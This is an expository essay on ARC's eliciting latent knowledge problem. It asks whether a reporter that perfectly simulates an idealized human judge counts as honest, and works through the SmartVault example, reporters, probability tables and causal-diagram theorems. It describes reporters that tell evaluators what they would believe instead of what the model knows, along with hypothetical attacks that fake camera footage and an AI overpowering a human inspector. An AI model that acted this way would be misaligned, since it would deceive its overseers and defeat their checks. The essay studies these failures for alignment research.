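# Ideal-judge definitions of correct answers in eliciting latent knowledge: does a perfect simulator of an idealized human count as honest?

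## The two reporters and the proposal to define correct answers by an ideal judge

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to tell people what it knows about the world, including things they cannot check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, named the problem. Knowledge is "latent" when a system has worked it out to do its job but does not show it in its ordinary output. For example, a model that predicts video outputs only video, but it may have to keep track of much that happens off camera to predict accurately.

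*Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for ARC by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), sets out the problem with a story about a diamond. The diamond is kept in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that can stop very sophisticated thieves if operated in the right combination. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators, so an AI does it. The AI is built around a predictor, a trained model that uses the camera's footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. The AI searches through many sequences, people judge the predicted footage, and the vault carries out a sequence whose footage looks good.

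Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake, or feed the camera a false picture, and the footage would look perfect. More cameras would help for a while, but searching for plans that look good on camera also means searching for plans that fool the cameras. Christiano and colleagues do not want the diamond's safety to depend on the cameras staying ahead of that search.

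They would rather get the answer from the predictor. If it can forecast what the camera will show after a thief tampers with the camera, something in its computation must reflect the tampering. They say the model "knows" (their quotation marks), meaning roughly that some feature of its computation reliably tracks the theft and that the forecast is correct because of this. To extract this knowledge, they add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" in plain language.

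### Two reporters that fit the same data

Nobody can label the hard cases, so the obvious plan is to train the reporter on easy ones. A weak AI runs the vault, so people can follow everything it does, including its clumsy attempts at tampering. They answer questions about what happened and train the reporter on their answers, hoping that it will keep answering well when a stronger AI runs the vault.

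To see what this training might produce, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor uses a Bayes net, a network of variables with an arrow wherever one variable depends on another and a probability for each value of a variable given the variables that point to it. The predictor fixes the variables for the footage so far and for the actions, calculates how probable the settings of all the other variables are, and reads off the rest of the video. Christiano and colleagues also assume that the people who label the data think with a Bayes net, but one with different variables. ARC grants that no real neural network or brain is this tidy. But it wants methods that work whatever form the predictor takes, so it can rule out any method that fails in this simple case.

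ARC hopes to get the direct translator, a reporter that computes the human's variables from the predictor's. Suppose the human has one variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space. The direct translator searches the points for the diamond, sets the human's variable to match, and uses that variable to answer questions.

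The human simulator skips nearly all of this. It takes only the footage, the actions and the predicted footage from the predictor, and runs the human's inference on them. It therefore fills in what the human would believe after watching the video, whereas the direct translator fills in what the human should believe.

Put the question "Is the diamond still in the room?" to both:

| What happens in the vault | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
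|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A skilled thief takes it and fakes the footage | The diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contains cases like the first two, where the people who answered were right. Both reporters give the same answers on those cases, so they get the same loss, the error score that training reduces, and the data favors neither. If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, the data favors the human simulator, because only it copies their mistakes. The last case matters most, but it is missing from the training data because people would get it wrong. The footage is identical in the first and last cases, so the human simulator has to answer both alike, while the direct translator changes its answer. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's account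 of a contest for solutions, describes a family of proposals that try to exploit this difference.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about the tie between the two reporters. In its model, an evaluator rewards each answer that agrees with the evaluator's own best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a pattern an agent can learn, then every agent that performs optimally under all conditions simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable agents may still produce the simulator. The theorem gives no estimate of how often this would happen. It also doesn't cover methods that select agents by their internal structure as well as their behavior. ARC tried several such methods, including penalties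 on complexity and computing time, but could not show that any of them works in the worst case.

The name "human simulator" can suggest a reporter that wants to please people. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, an essay written for readers who had taken it that way, points out that the problem can arise without this motive. A reporter that reasons for itself, much as a person would, never draws on what the predictor has worked out, so it cannot answer questions that a person could not. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on training language models under stronger and weaker oversight, still uses the pair of terms to introduce the problem.

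### When the model has no word for "diamond"

An answer is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it matches what the model believes. If a thief has fooled the predictor as well as the camera, the honest answer to the owner's question is "yes" and the truthful one is "no".

Both definitions assume that the question means something in the model's own terms. If the predictor had a variable for whether the diamond is in the room, a reporter could look it up, but the predictor may have no such variable. An ontology is the set of objects, properties and relations that a person or model uses to represent the world, and nothing in a predictor's training makes it adopt ours. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

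Christiano (2021) gives an example in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. A person thinks in terms of rigid objects, so it makes sense to ask how many things are in a bag. The AI thinks in terms of small parts that can move from one whole to another. Before it can answer, something has to group the parts into objects, and the AI may never have needed a rule for that to predict what a camera will show. The mapping also loses information. If the AI's model includes bacteria and the person's does not, the person learns only that Alice is sick, for no apparent reason.

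Christiano and colleagues expect worse than this. An AI might forecast events using principles about whole societies, without reference to what any individual believes or wants. They worry most about a messy mismatch, in which the parts of the model are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of human concepts and may not be anything a person would call a concept.

If the predictor's model of the world contains no diamonds, it is unclear what makes an answer to a question about a diamond correct. Defining the correct answer as whatever the direct translator says leaves open which translation is the right one. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues say they have "no precise way to specify what these functions should do", referring to the functions that translate the predictor's variables into the human's. They add that they cannot say precisely why such functions should exist at all.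 Their intuition is that the predictor's model and the human's model both make good predictions, presumably because each corresponds in some way to reality, so a translation should go from the predictor's model to reality and from there to the human's model. Nobody has a formal account of either step.

Friedl and colleagues set the difficulty aside by assuming that the AI and its developers share one set of variables. At the end of their paper, they ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that has no counterpart in the AI's picture of the world.

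ARC works around the gap by restricting itself to unambiguous questions. It counts a proposed training method as a failure only if the reporter gives a plainly wrong answer to a question about something concrete, in a situation that is a central example of its kind. A thief taking the diamond and leaving a fake is a central example of robbery. ARC does not require its reporter to be right about less central cases, such as someone replacing the diamond's atoms one at a time with other carbon atoms over many years. It thinks solving this "narrow" version of the problem may be enough for safety, because if AI systems can keep people safe in the plain sense of the word, people can work out the harder questions later.

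Christiano and colleagues write that "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment" in disputes over whether a model really knew that its answer was bad, and that they do not expect a formal definition of the problem before somebody solves it. They mean the judgment of researchers deciding whether a counterexample defeats a proposal. This is a rule for doing research without a definition, and it leaves open what makes an answer about the diamond correct.

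In an earlier online exchange, a reader objected that Christiano spoke of "the real answer" to a question without offering a way to tell real answers from fake ones, and that any real answer is ultimately a human answer because humans set up the whole process. Christiano replied that he did not think anyone had a precise general definition of answering questions honestly. But he said everyone can see that it differs from imitating what a human would say, because humans can be mistaken or manipulated. His example was a model that says nobody entered a datacenter when somebody had entered and doctored the surveillance logs to hide it.

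This answer seems right for ordinary people, but it depends on their being fallible. If the person is neither mistaken nor manipulated, Christiano's reason for keeping the two things apart no longer applies.

### The aliens' code and the ideal judge

A passage in ARC's report comes close to describing such a person. Christiano and colleagues suppose that people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, and note that this model might contain no familiar concepts, not even diamonds or robbers. To consider whether people would then be stuck, they imagine that the aliens simulating our universe give us the code, a computer big enough to run it, and a renderer that turns the result into video, in which we can watch ourselves walking and talking. Working out the simulation's rules unaided might have taken civilization tens of thousands of years. With the code, people could watch the simulation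 run step by step and look for the parts that correspond to chairs and people. The true correspondence might be obvious once they found it, and the whole search might take only a few years.

If people would recognize the right translation when they saw it, perhaps their recognition could be used to train the reporter. But ARC wants a description of how people would recognize the right translation for any model they were given. It does not expect anyone to have time to carry out the procedure, and would be satisfied if convinced that a team could do so with enough time. ARC has no such description, and says that without one, people still have a model that predicts very well and no way to interpret it.

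*ELK Thought Dump* (Abram Demski, 2022) takes a similar idea further. Demski points out that people can check someone else's beliefs only against their own, not against reality itself. One of the essay's proposals therefore has the reporter give the answer that perfect human inference would reach from a full record of the predictor's computation. Demski calls this a bit absurd, since it amounts to asking people to look at the predictor and see what they can figure out, but defends it by considering what would happen if someone offered a better reporter. If people would recognize that it was better after enough thought, their answers would already take its advice into account. If no amount of thought would persuade them, they could never have good reason to trust it.

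The argument shows at most that no reporter could earn more trust than this one. Whether its answers are right depends on how much human reasoning can work out, and Demski concedes that the result is little comfort to anyone who doubts human reasoning. The proposal also describes how to build a reporter but does not define a correct answer.

The definition is a short step away. Call a hypothetical human with improved reasoning, evidence or concepts an ideal judge. The ideal-judge definition states that an answer is correct if and only if the ideal judge would give it. In symbols, if J(q, x) is the answer that the judge would give to question q about situation x, then

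a is a correct answer to q in x ⇔ a = J(q, x).

As it stands, the proposal is only a schema. It doesn't specify whether the judge sees only the footage or also the predictor's workings, how long she can think, or what new concepts she may learn in the process. One clear attraction is that it gives "correct" a meaning even where the predictor's ontology has nothing resembling a diamond, because the judge has that concept and decides what to say.

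ARC does not adopt this definition. It lists defining "honesty" as a problem it is not engaging with, and it counts simulators of successively better-informed people as bad reporters, which would be odd if a sufficiently informed person's answer were correct by definition. In the alien comparison, too, the true correspondence already exists for people to find. The ideal-judge definition is an inference from such passages, and it goes beyond them by making the judge's answer the standard.

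An ideal-judge simulator is a reporter that gives, on every input, the answer the ideal judge would give. It closely resembles the human simulator, the reporter that ARC set out to avoid. The human simulator answered wrongly about the stolen diamond because the person it simulated would have done so. The ideal-judge simulator cannot fail in that way, since on this definition the judge is never wrong. If the definition holds, is a good enough simulator of the judge simply right?

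## Three ways to idealize a judge: better reasoning, better evidence, better concepts

Whether a perfect simulator of an idealized judge counts as honest depends on how the judge is idealized. A person can be wrong about the diamond because she reasons badly from what she sees, because she sees too little, or because she lacks a concept she needs to understand it. Fixing one of these faults leaves the others in place, and the simulator reproduces any that remain.

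Friedl and colleagues find the same three gaps between people and AI systems. The first is information. Astronomers had inferred that Neptune existed from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but they did not see it until Johann Galle pointed a telescope at it in September 1846. The second is the quality of one's model of the world. A drone and its operator may receive the same feed from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, but only the drone can turn the points into shapes. The third is reasoning, since an AI with more computing power may infer more from the same model. Friedl and colleagues mention this gap in a footnote, then set it aside by assuming that every agent makes the best possible use of its model.

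Descriptions of the human simulator often mention only one gap. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, for instance, describes the simulator as reporting what a judge would infer from limited evidence. But the drone's operator already has the whole feed, so more evidence would not help her. She needs better concepts, which here include both the categories she thinks in and what she knows about how things work.

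### A perfect reasoner can still be fooled

Christiano's essay on mismatched world models, the one with the bag of objects, puts both reporters into formulas. The human simulator becomes

HumanAnswer(q, w) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = w)).

Here q is the question and w is the observation, such as a video. Each s is a trajectory, one complete way events might go, including which objects exist and how they move. P(s) is the probability the person assigns to s before looking, and O(s) is what she would expect to observe if s happened. To compute P(s | O(s) = w), she discards every trajectory that would not have produced w and rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1. Answer puts the resulting distribution into words. If the question is whether there is a cat in the room, it might return "there was until recently, but it probably left just now".

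Christiano attributes this procedure to "an idealized human" because real people make mistakes and have limited powers of thought. Only this human's reasoning is ideal. P and O still belong to her own picture of the world, which may be incomplete, and she still sees only w.

The direct translator becomes

IntendedAnswer(q, w) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = w))).

The primes mark the AI's own trajectories, probabilities and expectations about observations. The new symbol c translates the AI's trajectories into the human's. For example, it might sort plants into the kinds that people recognize. The AI works out in its own terms what probably happened, translates the result, and answers using the same Answer function as before. Christiano worries that training will produce HumanAnswer instead, because HumanAnswer doesn't need c, which may be long and complicated.

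Both formulas start from the same w, but the reporters use different models to interpret it. So in this setting, a judge with a good enough model could in principle match the AI without any new evidence.

One can also think of the human simulator as an indirect translator. It takes the AI's trajectory s′, computes the video O′(s′) that would result, and then computes what a person would infer from that video. Christiano writes this as c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)). Any information about the trajectory that leaves no trace in the video is lost, however well the person reasons.

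### The vault in numbers

To see how much each improvement is worth, take some invented numbers. Before watching, a person puts 98% on the diamond staying where it is, 1.9% on a theft that the camera will show, and 0.1% on a theft hidden behind perfect fake footage. The footage then shows the diamond on its pedestal. This rules out the visible theft and leaves the other two possibilities, so

P(theft | normal footage) = 0.001 / (0.98 + 0.001) ≈ 0.00102,

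or about 0.1%. A careless viewer who never thought of fake footage would have said 0%. Perfect reasoning corrects her slightly, but she still answers that the diamond is in the room.

The predictor, meanwhile, puts the probability of theft at 99%, using information about transistors that she lacks. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that corrupts a computer's memory through physical principles no human understands, under conditions that look harmless to a person. Suppose such an attack leaves a certain pattern of voltages in the camera's memory chip. The pattern appears in 97% of thefts with faked footage, and in only one of every 100,000 cases where the diamond stays put. The predictor has inferred from the planned actions that the pattern will appear.

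A probe that reads the voltages correctly would give the judge better evidence. She would see the pattern, but as far as she knows, the pattern is equally likely whether or not the diamond is there, so her odds of theft would stay at 1 to 980. If she then learned the fact about transistors, she would know that the pattern is 97,000 times as likely after a faked theft (0.97 divided by 0.00001), and her odds would become 97,000 to 980, or about 99 to 1.

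| What the judge has | Chance that the diamond is gone | "Is the diamond still in the room?" |
|---|---|---|
| The footage, but no thought of fakes | 0% | Yes |
| The footage and perfect reasoning | 0.1% | Yes |
| The voltages as well | 0.1% | Yes |
| The transistor fact as well | 99% | No |

The voltages didn't help her until she knew what they meant. She could have managed without the probe, because she had the list of planned actions from the start, and a perfect reasoner who understood the chip could have worked out the voltages from that list, as the predictor did.

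Better concepts and reasoning are not always enough. In a variant of the story, the predictor also receives data from a motion sensor in the corridor, which the judge never sees. If a thief passes that sensor and leaves no other sign, the judge cannot detect the theft, however much physics she knows. The evaluator in Friedl and colleagues is in this position. Their formula for training feedback gives the evaluator a correct model of the world, which they concede is overly optimistic, and has it choose the most probable answer given what it can observe. All of its mistakes therefore come from missing evidence. Their theorem about simulating the evaluator still applies to it.

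Perfect reasoning can also let the judge learn things the predictor has not inferred. Christiano and colleagues point out that an AI that observed an encrypted message would find it prohibitively hard to recover the text. A judge who actually weighed every trajectory could recover it if the code were breakable in principle. If the thieves held up coded instructions in front of the camera, she could read them and learn of a plot that the predictor had not detected. Her answer would be true, but the predictor would not believe it, and no practical reporter could compute it.

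### Every better judge gets a better simulator

ARC's report contains a series of judges much like the ones in the table, though Christiano and colleagues use them to get better training labels, not to define a correct answer. They start with the observer who watches the footage and improve that labeler one step at a time. After each step, they look for a bad reporter that would fit the new labels as well as the direct translator does.

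The first change is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the episode herself, because she knows things that an observer has to guess. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and attacks through number 9. An observer happens to check 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and reports that all is well. A reporter that simulates the observer makes the same error, and training penalizes it for contradicting the operator's label.

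However, the observer could have thought of weakness 9. A reporter can simulate a person who checks all hundred weaknesses, and will then agree with the operator. Exact inference of this kind would take far too much computation, so ARC supposes that the reporter does the best inference it can. The reporter then misses the operator's tampering only where the predictor has missed it too. The direct translator is also wrong in those cases, so the labels don't favor the direct translator over this reporter.

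This judge is the idealized human of HumanAnswer, or as close to her as computation allows. The transistor attack defeats her, and it would also defeat the operator, who could set off such an attack only by luck and would be as surprised by the result as anyone watching.

If the judge lacks concepts, perhaps AI assistants can help her acquire them. ARC uses "doing science" to mean everything people do to improve their picture of the world, from reading books to running experiments. Several proposals for safely training assistants involve breaking a task into smaller and smaller pieces until a person can check the smallest ones. ARC assumes for the sake of argument that one of these proposals works, and that the assistants honestly describe what they find. With their help, an operator could carry out and label attacks that she could not have thought of before.

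This strategy may cost too much, because science may be a more expensive way of finding things out than gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network by adjusting it bit by bit to reduce its errors. ARC's example is a stronger successor to AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A successor that could also break down and explain why a protein folds as it does might cost much more to train. ARC wants a solution that adds little to the cost of training the predictor, so the assistants may run out of money before the judge has caught up. The reporter that defeats this strategy simulates a person with the best understanding that science can reach on that budget. ARC allows that someone might refute the counterexample by showing that groups of people can learn whatever gradient descent can, but it is unclear to ARC how they would do it.

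This is a weak objection to a definition, because a hypothetical judge can study for ten thousand years without using any real time or resources. The time and resources do matter to anyone who needs her answers to train a model.

ARC's last strategy leaves the learning to gradient descent and hands the judge the result. It uses imitative generalization, a speculative method that searches through possible changes to a person's picture of the world. In a simplified form, it chooses the change z that maximizes

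log Prior(z) + Σ log P_H(y | x, z),

where Prior(z) is how probable people consider the change. Each training example consists of a situation x, such as the earlier footage and a list of actions, and the footage y that followed. P_H(y | x, z) is the probability that people would have given to y if they had accepted z, and the sum runs over all the examples. A change scores well if people find it believable and if it would have helped them to predict what happened. Nobody has to try out every change, because a trained model estimates how people would predict with each one. A person then adopts the winner and uses it to operate the vault and label the results.

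ARC would like the winning change to teach her about transistors without altering her understanding of ordinary objects. But in the worst case, the one that led ARC to imagine the aliens' code, the best model lacks the familiar variables or uses their names for different things. A judge who adopted such a model could predict the footage very well but wouldn't know what to say about the diamond. She would understand transistors, but she would have lost the concepts used to ask the question. She needs both sets of concepts and a way to translate between them.

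ARC calls the bad reporter a "human simulator" throughout. A footnote at the end of the sequence explains that the reporter at that point does its best inference in the best model that humans can understand, and that ARC keeps the name for ease. So the name covers simulators of anyone from a hurried viewer to a person with the best available science, but it doesn't show that all of these reporters are bad. ARC calls each one bad because the predictor understands some attack that the simulated person does not. This reason would not apply to a judge who understood everything that the predictor does.

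### What the judge gets to see

More sensors would give such a judge better evidence than the footage alone. Suppose the vault has a scale under the pedestal that is right 99% of the time and whose errors are independent of the camera's. If it registers an empty pedestal, the judge multiplies her odds of theft, 1 to 980, by 99, which gives about 1 to 10, or a 9% chance. If a second such scale, independent of the first, agrees, the chance rises to 91%. She needs no new concepts for this, since she knows what an empty scale means.

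But the plan may also make the scale show the usual weight. A judge who trusts the scale then divides her odds of theft by 99 instead. Her estimate of theft falls from 0.1% to about 0.001%, so the extra evidence has made her more confident in the wrong answer.

If the vault's AI is capable enough, a human visitor's report is no more trustworthy than a scale's reading. Christiano and colleagues consider sending someone to look at the diamond and write a report, but worry that the AI would overpower the visitor and write the report itself. Christiano's essay on mismatched models describes another problem with letting AI helpers build the sensors. If a helper builds them from machinery that people do not understand, people have to ask the helper how the readings relate to the world, which again raises the question of whether an AI's answers are honest.

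The predictor's internal state is a different kind of evidence. It contains whatever the predictor has inferred about the theft, even if the thief has fooled every sensor in the building, but the judge still has to understand it. If a single neuron tracked whether the diamond was in the room, she could look at that neuron. In the hard cases, however, familiar concepts are very complicated functions of the internal state, and ARC warns that a reporter can then more or less make up the structure that investigators hope to find. A judge with only her present concepts would struggle to interpret the internal state, as the drone's operator would with the lidar feed.

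Suppose she can read it. She finds that the predictor gives 99% probability to a state she would call the theft of the diamond, so she answers that the diamond is gone. She has taken P′(s′ | O′(s′) = w) from the predictor, applied c, and answered the question, so her answer is IntendedAnswer. It is also the honest answer, because it matches the predictor's beliefs.

This works only if the judge keeps her own opinions out of her answers. Friedl and colleagues describe a football referee who wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes. The linesmen correctly report that a player was onside, but he rules the goal out. He is honest, because he believes his call is right, but the call is false. A judge who could read his mind would find both the linesmen's reports and his delusion about them. If asked whether the player was offside, she would say no, which is true but is not what the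 referee believes. To get honest answers from her, one has to ask what the predictor believes and have her translate that belief without correcting it.

The best evidence is the facts themselves. If the judge knows which trajectory occurred, she has no probabilities left to weigh, and Answer gives her the truth. ARC comes near this standard when it restricts ELK to questions whose right answer would be "unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening in the world". However, ARC is choosing which questions to ask, and does not say that this person's verdict makes an answer right. Understanding what is happening also takes more than having the facts. If the judge received them as a list of atom positions, she would still have to find the diamond in it, as people would with the aliens' code.

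In the vault example, if the predictor's probabilities are accurate, the diamond is still on its pedestal in about one in a hundred of the cases where the predictor puts theft at 99%. In those cases, the judge who reads the predictor's internal state says that the diamond is gone, an honest but false answer, while the judge who has the facts says that it is there.

Friedl and colleagues define an agent's honest answer as the one its own model makes most probable, given what it observes. They prove that this answer is also true if the agent's observations are enough to settle the question and the agent is capable enough to use them. The referee with the delusion is not capable enough. Another of their referees has insufficient observations, because he relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and passes on one of their rare mistakes. The result holds for almost all environments in which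 the agent's answer does not affect the thing it is asked about.

A reporter cannot perfectly simulate a judge who knows all the facts, because it has no access to facts that the predictor has missed. It can only guess what she would say. Since she is always right, its best guess at her verdict is also its best guess at the truth, which is the honest answer. Friedl and colleagues remark that an infallible evaluator can never give an agent a reason to distinguish the evaluator's verdict from the truth. An honest reporter and one that tries to predict this judge would therefore give the same answers, including the same mistakes.

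### Which judges remove the difference

The table assumes that the judge reasons perfectly, since any other judge has more ways to go wrong. It compares her answers with the direct translator's, depending on what she sees and whether she can understand it. The last column also assumes that she keeps her old concepts and can relate the new ones to them.

| Her evidence | With her present concepts | With the predictor's concepts as well |
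|---|---|---|
| Footage and actions | Wrong about thefts like the transistor attack | Same answers if the predictor has no other evidence |
| More sensors | Wrong if the attack fools those sensors too | Same answers if the sensors make up for whatever else the predictor has |
| The predictor's internal state | Cannot read it | Same answers, if she translates without correcting |
| The facts | True answers if someone states them in her terms | True answers, which are the same when the predictor is right |

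A simulator gives the direct translator's answers if it simulates a judge who reads and translates the internal state, or if it makes the best possible guess at the verdict of a judge who has the facts. A simulator of a judge whose only improvement is perfect reasoning is still the reporter that ARC wanted to avoid. Extra sensors improve the judge only as long as nobody has tampered with them.

Even with the right evidence, a judge with new concepts can disagree with the direct translator about some questions, because IntendedAnswer uses only the concepts people have now. Christiano and colleagues describe Alice asking Bob for a random number between 1 and 10. Bob says 7, and nobody knows that tiny machines in his brain have influenced a neuron. If Alice asks a reporter why Bob said 7, ARC accepts the answer that it was random, because people already treat the detailed chemistry of neurons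 as random. A judge who had learned about the machines would mention them, so the reporter's answer would be incorrect under the ideal-judge definition. Christiano tentatively thinks this sort of gap does little harm, because events people cannot understand are a problem only if they have consequences people can understand.

The judge and the direct translator do agree about whether a thief has taken the diamond, as long as the judge can translate the predictor's terms into her own. In IntendedAnswer, c does this translation. The ideal-judge definition doesn't mention c, but it needs a judge who can do the same translation.

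## The argument that a perfect simulator of the ideal judge is always correct

If the ideal judge's verdict decides which answers are correct, a reporter that always gives her verdict seems unable to go wrong. The argument runs as follows:

1. An answer is correct if and only if the ideal judge would give it.
2. The ideal-judge simulator always gives the answer that the ideal judge would give.
3. So the ideal-judge simulator is always correct.
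4. The direct translator is also always correct when the predictor's beliefs are true.
5. So the two reporters give the same answers.

ARC does not make this argument and never adopted the definition it starts from. Line 3 does follow from lines 1 and 2. Let R(q, x) be the simulator's answer to question q about situation x. R(q, x) equals J(q, x) by line 2, and J(q, x) is the correct answer by line 1, so R(q, x) is correct.

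The same reasoning works for any judge. If the judge answered "yes" to every question, line 1 would make "yes" the correct answer to every question, and a reporter that could only say "yes" would never make a mistake. The first three lines therefore give no reason to trust the simulator unless there is already a reason to trust the judge.

### Testing the premises

Line 1 has absurd results if the judge is badly chosen. If the ideal judge is the one who reasons perfectly but sees only the footage and the actions, she misses the transistor attack. Her answer that the diamond is in the room is then correct under line 1, and the human simulator that ARC set out to avoid is a perfect reporter.

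Most people would conclude that she is the wrong judge because the diamond is in the thief's bag, a fact that doesn't depend on her verdict. So line 1 is not a convention that works for every judge. It is believable only if people have some other reason to accept the judge's answers, and it is hard to describe such a judge without saying that her answers are correct.

Line 1 also assumes that she would give exactly one answer. If she replied "I can't tell", that would become the correct answer, and a reporter that revealed the theft would be wrong. If different ways of spending her years of study led her to different verdicts, J(q, x) would have no definite value until someone specified the curriculum.

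Line 2 is true by definition, but there may be no reporter that fits the definition. A reporter works from the predictor's internal state, which we can call z(x). If two situations leave the predictor in the same state, the reporter has to treat them alike. It can therefore match the judge everywhere only if

z(x) = z(x′) ⇒ J(q, x) = J(q, x′)

for every question and every pair of situations. A judge who reads the predictor's internal state and nothing else meets this condition. So does one who sees only the footage and the actions, because the predictor has those too.

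A judge who knows all the facts does not meet this condition, because her answers can differ between two situations that leave the predictor in the same state. A reporter that makes the best possible guess at her verdict may be very useful, but it is not a perfect simulator, so line 3 of the argument does not apply to it.

Under line 1's definition of "correct", line 4 means that the judge would agree with the faithful translation of any true belief. Line 4 sounds obvious because a faithful translation of a true belief should be true, but a judge who has only the footage would not always agree with it. After the transistor attack, the predictor rightly believes that the diamond is gone and the direct translator reports this, yet the answer is incorrect by definition because the judge says otherwise. Accepting both line 1 and line 4 therefore already rules out a judge who has only the footage.

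Line 4 can also fail because the judge knows too much. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that knows viruses cause flu, while its questioners blame miasma, or bad air. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and someone asks whether miasma was present. ARC would like the AI to say yes if the guests had flu, because something real causes the illnesses that people attribute to miasma, and no if a terrorist had poisoned everyone on the guest list. The direct translator should therefore answer "yes" in the flu case, but an ideal judge who had studied virology would answer that there is no such thing as miasma.

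All of the predictor's relevant beliefs are true in this example, but the translator's answer differs from the judge's. ARC would not count this case as a failure of a training method, because it thinks the idea of miasma is too vague for a question about it to be unambiguous. Line 4 holds if it is also restricted to unambiguous questions, since the direct translator agrees with a well-informed judge on questions whose terms still make sense to her after she has learned what the predictor knows. "Is the diamond still in the room?" is presumably one of these.

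Line 5 drops line 4's condition that the predictor's beliefs are true. When a thief fools the predictor, the direct translator disagrees with a judge who knows the facts but still agrees with one who only translates the predictor's internal state. If the translating judge sets the standard, a "correct" answer is an honest one and can be false. So line 3 can mean that the simulator is always truthful or that it is always honest, depending on the judge. The argument supports only a narrower claim than line 5, which is that with a suitable judge, the simulator and the direct translator give the same answers to unambiguous questions that the predictor is right about.

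### What the argument leaves open

Even this narrower conclusion covers only the two reporters' answers. Nothing in the five lines requires the reporters to share any step in producing them. One may use the predictor's beliefs about the diamond while the other works out what a person would think.

It also doesn't follow that training would produce either of them. The argument assumes a perfect simulator, but a developer has only a set of labelled examples, which can't distinguish between reporters that fit them equally well. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out that a reporter could learn to reason for itself in many ways, of which reasoning like a human is only one, and still perform perfectly on the training set. In *ELK Thought Dump*, Demski treats a strong correlation between a reporter's statements and the facts as both necessary and sufficient for trusting it, but warns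 that a correlation in the training data may not hold once the system is in use. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes a method for drawing out what a language model knows about an ideal evaluator, which would be unnecessary if ordinary training reliably did so.

The conclusion also does not hold for a simulator of an ordinary person. Let H(q, x) be that person's answer. A perfect simulator of this person is correct exactly when H(q, x) = J(q, x). H and J should agree on every training example, since developers choose examples that people can judge, but they differ on the transistor attack.

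### Truth and honesty in a causal diagram

Friedl and colleagues prove their results about this last problem using causal influence diagrams. A causal influence diagram is a Bayes net that also has decision variables, which an agent chooses, and utility variables, which score the outcome. The remaining variables describe the environment. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when it decides, and arrows into a utility show what the score depends on. A policy gives the probability of each decision for each possible observation. The optimal policy has the highest expected score.

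In one of their examples, an agent reads pieces of code and predicts whether each one is correct. Let Y be whether the code is correct, D the agent's answer, and E the verdict of a human engineer. The utility U is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise. The engineer can tell whether simple code is correct, but she has to guess when somebody has written the code to hide a subtle fault. U can depend on her verdict, but it cannot depend directly on Y when she cannot observe Y.

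The diagram also represents changes in conditions. Moving from ordinary code to code with hidden faults, for instance, changes the probabilities of some variables and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a rule that assigns a policy to every such change, and call the agent robustly capable if each assigned policy is optimal.

They illustrate this with an AI that answers questions about the weather from a station's readings. The AI learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed and now always shows "no wind". If a second station checks its answers, a robustly capable AI stops repeating the reading and makes its best estimate of the wind from the temperature and rainfall. Robust capability is a very high standard, since the AI has to do as well as possible under every change that the diagram allows.

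To separate truth from belief, they use two versions of the diagram. One describes the environment as it is, and the other describes it as the agent believes it to be. Write P_world and P_agent for the probabilities in each, and o for what the agent observes. For a question about Y, they define

y is a truthful answer ⇔ Y = y

y is an honest answer ⇔ P_agent(Y = y | o) ≥ P_agent(Y = ŷ | o) for every possible value ŷ.

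An honest answer is the agent's best guess. A policy is truthful if all of its answers are truthful, and an agent is truthful if all of its policies are. Honesty extends to policies and agents in the same way. Any agent can be honest, but no agent can always be truthful about things it has no way to find out.

Friedl and colleagues' definition is for questions that ask for an agent's best guess. They note that it would have to change for questions that ask for something else, such as the agent's probability for each value. This matters when the agent is unsure. Suppose it gives sunshine a 40% chance, rain 30% and fog 30%. Its honest best guess is "sunshine", even though it thinks the weather probably won't be sunny. By the same rule, a predictor that puts the chance of theft at 51% honestly answers that the diamond is gone, just as it would at 99%.

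### When an honest agent must be truthful

Line 4 of the argument assumes that the predictor's beliefs are true. Theorem 4.1 gives the conditions under which honest answers must be true. The agent must be "in a position to correctly guess" Y, meaning that for each possible observation there is a single most likely value of Y, and that this value is almost certainly right. In suitable environments, the honest policies of a sufficiently capable agent are then exactly the truthful ones.

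The condition allows no errors that have a positive probability, despite the word "guess". If the most likely value had only a 99% chance of being right, the agent would be wrong 1% of the time and would fail the condition. Friedl and colleagues prove that being in a position to guess is the same as being in a position to know, with all of the probability on one value. The theorem therefore does not cover the predictor that correctly puts the chance of theft at 99%.

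The proof measures capability by regret, the expected score an agent loses by not using the optimal policy. It relies on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who also co-wrote this paper. They showed that if an agent's regret is small under every change in conditions, its picture of the environment must be nearly accurate, because an agent with a badly wrong picture would handle at least one of those changes badly. In the version that Friedl and colleagues use, each probability in the agent's diagram differs from the true one by at most some multiple of the regret, δ.

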